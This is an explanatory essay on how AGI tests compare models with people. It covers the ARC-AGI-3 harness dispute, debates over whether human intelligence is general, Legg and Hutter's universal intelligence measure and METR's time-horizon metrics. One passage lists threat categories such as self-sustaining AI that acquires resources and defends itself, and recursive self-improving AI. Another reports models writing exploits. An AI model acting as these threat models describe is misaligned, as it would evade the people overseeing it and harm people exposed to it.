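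Auxiliary demands can distort a comparison with people even when everyone sees the same questions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "the dogs that the man near the cars feeds are hungry", in which "are" has to agree with "dogs". People did better than the models on the hardest sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He repeated the test after adding a few worked examples to the models' instructions to match this help. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

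Lampinen's result, obtained by giving the models a few examples, removes the original evidence that they are worse than people at processing such sentences. It does not show that they process them the way people do.

It has been harder to settle whether language models can reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model could match or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, for instance, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

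Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting. To find the letter two places after M in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate M and count forward from it. Language models at the time were bad at this unless they could run a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but this takes them little effort because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

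If Webb and colleagues are right, the models failed at counting, which the test was not meant to measure. But defenders of AI could explain away almost any failure by finding some step that the model is bad at, so the explanation needs its own evidence. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra step separately. If a model can reliably name the letter two places after M in a shuffled alphabet but still fails the analogies, counting is not the problem. If it fails at both, its score on the analogy test shows very little about its ability to reason by analogy.

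### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest known effect of this kind on an AGI test comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out by playing. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games and found two causes in the official harness.

After every move, the harness discarded the reasoning the model had written for itself before acting. At the next move, the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out again what it had been trying to do. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, roughly what a model might use on a single level.

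OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises the model's older material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The new score is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the harness explained much, but not all, of the gap between the model and people.

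When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the private games both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort. When effort is equal, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the notes that the harness keeps, but ARC Prize does not say.

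ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the standard harness. The harness treats every company's model alike, which makes the scores comparable. It also contains all the information needed to solve the games, as long as the model writes down what matters. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of the ability that the games test.

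OpenAI rejects the standard harness because it doesn't match how its models work in practice. They are trained to keep their reasoning during a task, and they do so in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex. OpenAI therefore recommends judging models with these settings switched on. It has an interest in this advice, since the settings raise its scores and the advice directs developers to its own Responses API. But ARC Prize's results for Astra confirm the effect, and the news site TNW points out that any developer can use the same features. Other companies' models can gain from a better harness too. With one built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

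For a comparison with people, OpenAI has the better argument. The human testers remembered their own plans between moves, so discarding the model's reasoning added a demand that they didn't face. The comparison is still inexact, because people forget things and a model with a full record does not. The testers also had no scratch pad, while the models in both harnesses can keep written notes.

ARC Prize's argument is stronger when the aim is to compare models with each other. Even then, identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison, because losing its reasoning may harm one company's model more than another's. In the linear model, the same harness can lower each AI's intercept by a different amount. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is the sensible solution as long as people don't mix them. TNW admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%,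 although the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

### Solutions that people would not use

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing a model's success on new problems, in fair conditions, merely because its method is not human. In their example, a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a model that had learned a general method of adding would be competent, even if no human had ever added that way.

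They also warn against building human biology into the definition of an ability. If remembering is defined as storing information in neurons, then no computer can remember anything, and no experiment could show otherwise. They would define abilities by how a system processes information, which leaves open whether a machine has them.

Beger and colleagues say explicitly that an unintended rule is not an incorrect one, although their marking of the grid puzzles might look chauvinistic, since they marked rules down for not being the ones the designers had in mind. Sorting colours by number is strange, but the better objection is that the rule would break if somebody gave the colours different numbers, while a person's rule about the middle of the row would still work. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models depend on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as well.

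Other differences from people need not count against a model. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B as it read their new puzzles. The model grouped the puzzles more by what happens to the objects, such as whether they move or change colour, than by the designers' ideas, such as "inside and outside". That is a reasonable way to sort puzzles, and the pattern held when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. They have not shown that the model uses these groups to find its answers. The better reason to doubt its competence is that it often solved some of a puzzle's ten grids and failed the others.

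Another reason Beger and colleagues have for wanting human-like concepts is that people have to work with these systems. A model that reaches correct answers by rules nobody else can follow is hard to check and correct. That is a good reason to prefer a model that reasons about objects over one that reasons about colour codes, but a model could be hard to work with and still be competent.

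## Whether human intelligence is itself general

A machine can do things that people cannot, but AGI tests rarely include such things because test designers mostly treat people as the standard example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks this is a mistake. In late 2025 he said on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion" and that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

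### The argument from specialisation

LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). In outline:

1. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival in the physical world, such as moving around, handling objects and planning.
2. At many other tasks, people never reach a high level, however hard they train.
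3. People cannot perceive their own blind spots, so the tasks they can do look to them like everything there is to do.
4. Human intelligence is therefore specialised. Calling it general is circular, because people have defined generality by what they can do themselves.
5. So a definition or test that takes people as its measure cannot establish that a machine is general.

Goldfeder and colleagues support the first step with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Walking seems simple to us only because our ancestors' lives depended on it.

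Goldfeder and colleagues' main example for the second step is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. He is about as good as human talent and practice can make anyone, yet computer programs play far better and are no longer especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun attributes this to people's lack of memory for searching through possible moves. If each position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences.

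But the chess example shows a limit on how well people play, not on how many things they can learn. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that they denied only that people can adapt to such tasks "at a high level". But if a high level means the level of the best machine, people will become less general every time somebody writes a better program, even though their abilities haven't changed.

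### Tasks at which people are weak

Other examples fit the argument better, such as echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention. A bat can catch a moth in the dark by listening to echoes. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, but much less precisely than bats do.

Vision is another example. If the dots in every photograph were rearranged in the same random order, the scrambled pictures would contain all the information in the originals. Yet people could hardly learn to tell cats from dogs in them, because human vision relies on neighbouring dots belonging together. A program that treats each dot as a separate number and ignores which dots are neighbours would learn the task exactly as well from the scrambled pictures as from the originals.

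People are also poor at predicting text. This skill can be measured in bits per character. A predictor that typically gives the right character a probability of one half needs 1 bit, and a worse predictor needs more. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported that people needed about 1 bit per character of English and the best programs about 1.5. Language models, which are trained on this task, have since overtaken people.

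Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score nor Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties has an entry for echolocation, scrambled pictures or predicting the next word. This is reasonable in a test of human abilities, but such a test cannot detect some differences between machines. For example, two systems could both get an AGI score of 100 even if only one of them had the very valuable ability to work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

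The claim about blind spots seems too strong. People cannot feel which abilities they lack, but they can learn about them, as biologists did when they discovered how bats navigate and engineers did when they built sonar. Test designers could include many tasks that people do badly, and they leave them out mainly because they want to compare machines with people. They can't include tasks that nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how many there are.

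### General or universal?

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence means doing well in every computable environment, which no person does. For Hassabis, general intelligence requires only that a system's design would let it learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program.

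Hassabis also pointed out that, although Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence against the second step of the argument, since calculus did not help anyone survive on the savannah. However, it is evidence about what people can do together. No individual could design a 747 without help, and most tests use an individual as the baseline.

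Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine. Even if it is, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems.

Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and a rule determines for each setting of the switches whether a bell rings. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. A rule with no pattern can only be written as a list with one entry per setting, and no brain could hold such a list. Almost all possible rules are like this, so a brain could hold only a tiny fraction of them.

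No computer could hold the list either, so the counting argument applies to every physical system and cannot show that people are more specialised than a machine might be. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An old home computer would be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. He also requires the ability to learn, but "given enough time" allows a learner too slow to be useful. It would be more informative to ask how many of the patterned rules a person or machine can learn in a realistic time.

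### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely and no method tries the same solution twice. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system able to do anything computable is not feasible.

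A similar result for prediction is easier to follow. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green four times, and a learner who has seen three flashes has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. For each one that ends in red, there is another that has the same first three flashes and ends in green. A learner who always predicts the same colour again will therefore be right in 8 of the 16 sequences. So will a learner who always predicts a change, and so will one who uses expert knowledge of lamps.

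That is true only if all 16 sequences are equally likely, and in practice they are not. Most lamps stay on one colour, alternate or follow some cycle, so a learner who looks for these patterns will beat one who doesn't. The theorem's assumption looks even less realistic for longer sequences. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 flashes, fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. The average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody could learn to predict. A learner who does no better than a coin toss on that average could still excel at every problem that has a structure.

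The theorem proves that no method is best at everything, and Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But this is equally true of a person, GPT-6 Astra and a coin, so we cannot use the theorem to determine which of them is the most general. It also does not rule out AGI in the human-breadth sense, since people already have the abilities that this would require.

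Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who learns to add can do infinitely many different sums without dividing her effort among them. They accept that learning several tasks together can help if the tasks have a common structure, though they warn that it can also hurt if the tasks compete for the same parts of a model. For example, they doubt that one system that folds both proteins and laundry would match AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They may be right about that pair, but the theorem does not settle the question, which requires building both systems and comparing them.

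### Legg and Hutter's measure

An average over all environments makes more sense if it gives simple environments more weight, and Legg and Hutter defined intelligence this way. They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One environment might be a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

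The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled to a maximum of 1. *K* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on Legg and Hutter's average, so the no free lunch theorem does not apply.

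Consider just two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one of 10 bits. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one. Agent B expects 0.8 and 1.0. Their scores are:

A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024 = 0.1126

B: 0.8/8 + 1.0/1024 = 0.1010

A scores higher, although B is nearly as good in the simple environment and perfect in the complex one. There can be many more 10-bit environments than 3-bit ones, which makes up for some of the difference. But the weights add up to no more than 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments add very little to the score. An office, with its people, documents and history, would presumably need an extremely long program.

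Deep Blue scores very low by this measure, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected result. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain processes information from the senses, which makes it "quite specialised". Legg, who gave AGI its name, therefore shared some of LeCun's doubts that human intelligence is general.

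### Why nobody can calculate it

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives the halting problem as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. Finding an environment's complexity requires checking whether any shorter program produces it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that is just slow.

Complexity also depends on the *reference machine*, roughly the programming language used to write the programs. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. Changing the language can add at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million. If another language swapped the lengths of the 3-bit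 and 10-bit environments above, A would score 0.013 and B 0.126, making B the more intelligent agent.

Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. Although the universal measure has no human baseline, it still depends on a person's choice of reference machine.

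### Tests built from the theory

Legg and Hutter suggested approximating universal intelligence in practice by generating random programs, using each as an environment and weighting the agent's scores by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) developed this into a working measure for computer agents.

José Hernández-Orallo had already based a test on related mathematics in the late 1990s. His C-test asks people to continue series of letters whose complexity a computer has calculated. An easy series is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m, and a harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g. People's scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. He planned to try the C-test on machines too, but then Sanghi and Dowe's short Perl program got respectable scores on IQ tests, which suggested that a specialised program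 could also do well on letter series.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe then designed a test with interactive environments. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) explains why the test does not simply sample environments by Legg and Hutter's weights. An environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time. Many simple environments would also be useless, for example because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. And it isn't obvious that an agent that masters every environment below 20 bits and fails in every one above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well throughout.

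In their prototype, Λone, the test-taker moves between cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in a pattern and leave positive and negative rewards respectively. The best strategy is to work out the pattern and follow Good. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and someone who moves at random can expect an average of zero. The connections between cells are arbitrary because people and many animals are naturally good at navigating a flat grid. Chollet made the opposite choice for ARC-AGI, whose puzzles deliberately rely on people's sense of space. The test has seven environments of three to nine cells each and a total of 350 moves, which takes a person a little over 20 minutes.

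Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested people and a program in the same environments. The program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The results did not show the advantage for people that the experimenters had expected.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues offer several explanations in their 2012 account. The environments were simple enough for the program's table to cover. Each exercise was independent, so people could not apply what they had learned in one to the next. Good and Evil did not react to the test-taker, and there was no random noise. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), added other learning agents that could cooperate or compete, as a step towards testing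 social intelligence.

People do beat Q-learning on some equally simple tasks. In Ruge (2018), 85 people learned more efficiently than the program which of four responses went with each of four stimuli. But people do not always outperform animals. Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) put people through a virtual version of a maze that mice had explored in an earlier study, and the two species performed similarly. Mice would therefore score at about the human level on a test made of mazes, just as Q-learning, which relies on a table of rewards, did on Λone.

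Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that Λone fails to capture some components of intelligence. This is surely right, but they concluded it because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If a universal test is acceptable only when people outscore simple programs, people's judgement still determines what counts as intelligence, even though none of the tasks is a human one. The other option is to accept the result and say that people have no great universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter thought possible, but then almost nobody would care much about universal intelligence.

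### What "general" should cover

Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues, avoid the problem by explicitly limiting their definitions to the human range. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms and reject both definitions as inconsistent. They interpret "general" too strictly. A general practitioner does not treat animals and a general store does not sell everything, but both terms are useful because people know the range they refer to. As long as a test's designers state the range, a high score can show generality within it. The main drawback is that such a test gives no credit for abilities outside the human range, and some of these, like predicting the shapes of proteins, are valuable.

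Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system adapts when its resources are limited. The AI researcher Pei Wang requires a system to cope with too little knowledge and too few resources, like a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient before the test results arrive. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes Wang's definition and a similar one by Xu, which requires adaptation to an open environment with limited computing power. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, also defines intelligence as adaptation, and thinks of AGI as an artificial scientist. These definitions exclude a search engine, which stores enormous amounts of knowledge but adapts little, and a program that succeeds only by trying every possibility.

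Legg and Hutter object that the clause about resources is superfluous if all real systems have limited resources, and wrong otherwise. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. That is a good reason not to divide intelligence by brain size, but a test always has a time limit and a budget, so a tester has to decide how to count resources, and the choice affects the result. Suppose one system masters a game in 10 rounds with an hour of computing per round, and another needs 1,000 rounds at a second each. The first needs a hundredth of the experience but takes ten hours, while the second takes about 17 minutes.

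Measuring adaptation still requires choosing a range of tasks, because a system may adapt quickly to card games and slowly to mazes. Wang's definition does not specify how much each should count.

The third option is to stop using the term AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI". According to Fletcher and Khan, he would say it had arrived when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without employers realising they were AI. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

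Their proposal has some of the faults they find in others. They reject OpenAI's definition because nobody could test an ever-growing list of jobs, but checking that a system can learn to beat people at everything would also require an endless list. They object to using people as the yardstick, yet half of their definition compares systems with people. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and they leave others to define "useful". If it means useful to people, human interests will still determine what the test contains, though human abilities will no longer limit it. The test would certainly include protein folding, but it would include echolocation only if someone needed a robot that could navigate in the dark.

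## What passing says about advanced AI

Many people ask whether a system is an AGI because they expect AGI to transform research, the economy or security. They infer that a system that passes an AGI test could do this. That inference would need separate evidence, even if the test showed that the system could do what people can do. The capabilities with the largest effects may not be ones that ordinary people have.

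### Which capabilities would matter

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately allowed for systems that lack many human abilities. His definition is hard to use in advance because nobody can confirm such a change until it is well under way.

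Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the AGI score out of 100, describe more specific kinds of AI. They say that any of these could arrive before or after AGI:

- *Pandemic AI* can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out complex attacks on targets such as power grids and banks.
- *Self-sustaining AI* can run indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend itself.
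- *Recursive AI* can do all the work of AI research and development and produce much better AI without people.
- *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

AI companies have similar lists in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take when a model reaches a given level of capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate categories for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Neither company defines these levels by a score on an AGI test.

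### Capabilities without a passing score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. In its post discussing that score, OpenAI also said that the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and the conjecture is that in any graph that can't be split by cutting one line, one can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s.

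Part of the low score came from the harness, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model did worse than the average human tester on the public games. If the proof is correct, a system can make a real contribution to research while doing badly at learning simple games. One proof does not transform science, though, and the claim comes from the company that sells the model.

The evidence on security is more systematic. The benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to break into the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5% on ExploitBench and 30.3% on ExploitGym. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 70% and 22%. But Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so anyone who used that test of learning to judge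 which model was better at hacking would have picked the wrong one.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Its evidence comes from targeted tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included discussions of the flaws in that test, so OpenAI made a new set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra succeeded on 39% of these and Sol on 5.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments, experts found that without its safeguards Astra could use unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers.

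Ordinary educated adults can't write exploits or engineer a virus, so a test based on what most adults can do has no reason to include these skills. A system could therefore be harmless or dangerous whatever its score on such a test. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about benefits. They think human intelligence is specialised and point out that people are still very useful, so AI need not be general to be groundbreaking.

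Replacement AI, by contrast, would do almost all tasks better than people, so it would need nearly every ability on the AGI tests, as well as the physical skills that many of them leave out. Failing a broad test is therefore good evidence that a system cannot replace most workers, though it is poor evidence that the system lacks a narrower ability, such as being able to break into a bank.

### What came with Astra's high score

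If passing ARC-AGI-3 were enough to show that a system has transformative capabilities, Astra should have improved greatly at real work as well as at games. The table compares it with Sol. All the figures are OpenAI's except Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, and both models' ARC-AGI-3 scores are from ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 62.7% |
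| Terminal-Bench Science | Academic | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | Professional work | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| MedChemBench | Science and health | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Science and health | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra was much better at some scientific and office work, but it barely improved on LifeSciBench, where it had 40 points left to gain. Point gains on different benchmarks are not strictly comparable, since the remaining tasks may be unusually hard or have faulty answers. Even so, whatever made Astra much better at learning games did not make it much better at everything else.

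Astra has also contributed to mathematics. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that limit to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra then helped lower it to 186. This is impressive work, but real interest rates hardly moved when the model came out, so investors apparently did not expect it to transform the economy.

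Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not "a direct predictor of automation" and that they leave economic measurements to others. A broader test than ARC-AGI-3 would therefore not settle the question of automation either. One reason is that separate test questions do not show how mistakes add up. If a job has 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the job only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The system may also cost more than the worker, or its users may have to check everything it does.

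In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues expect each of the ten mental faculties to matter for some kind of real work, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tries to get closer to measuring AI's consequences by testing how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the model usually finishes sooner.

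METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has the model attempt every task several times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1. The model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, 80% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is one hour, so a company that needs reliable work would find the model much less capable than its four-hour horizon suggests.

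The curve also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore could not assume a 50% chance of success on any particular task.

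The tasks are almost all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* divides the original 170 into 97 tasks lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, 66 that took people 30 seconds or less, and only seven long tasks in AI research. In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others (METR, 2026).

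The shortage of long tasks matters more as models improve, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks.

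The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimate of how long the horizon has taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Both estimates used mostly the same models, so the change of tasks probably accounts for much of the apparent acceleration.

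### Longer tasks and messier ones

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)), from about one working week to ten.

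The models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

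Witkin thinks the original time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. The tasks had to be scored automatically, so they left little room for judgement. Models didn't have to work with or compete against other people or agents. Few tasks required them to conserve a limited resource or carried severe penalties for mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. It also found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks were used.

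These are good reasons not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of somebody's job. But Witkin goes too far in treating the trend as almost meaningless. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. So the growth trend may be fairly general, even though the horizon in hours differs widely between fields.

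In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also disputes the trend. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, he argues that horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but the companies did not choose the tasks at random. If staff give better models harder and vaguer work, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the models' ability, and this may partly explain the slower growth.

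### Measuring automated AI research

Recursive AI would do AI research without people. A more modest and more immediate question is how much AI already speeds the research up.

METR's *expenditure horizon* compares AI with people on a single research problem. It is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, and AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first attempt to measure it, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

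METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People would have achieved about 4% with the full budget. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best models were worth using only for small improvements. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The six models did not include Astra.

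METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, has a much broader scope. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

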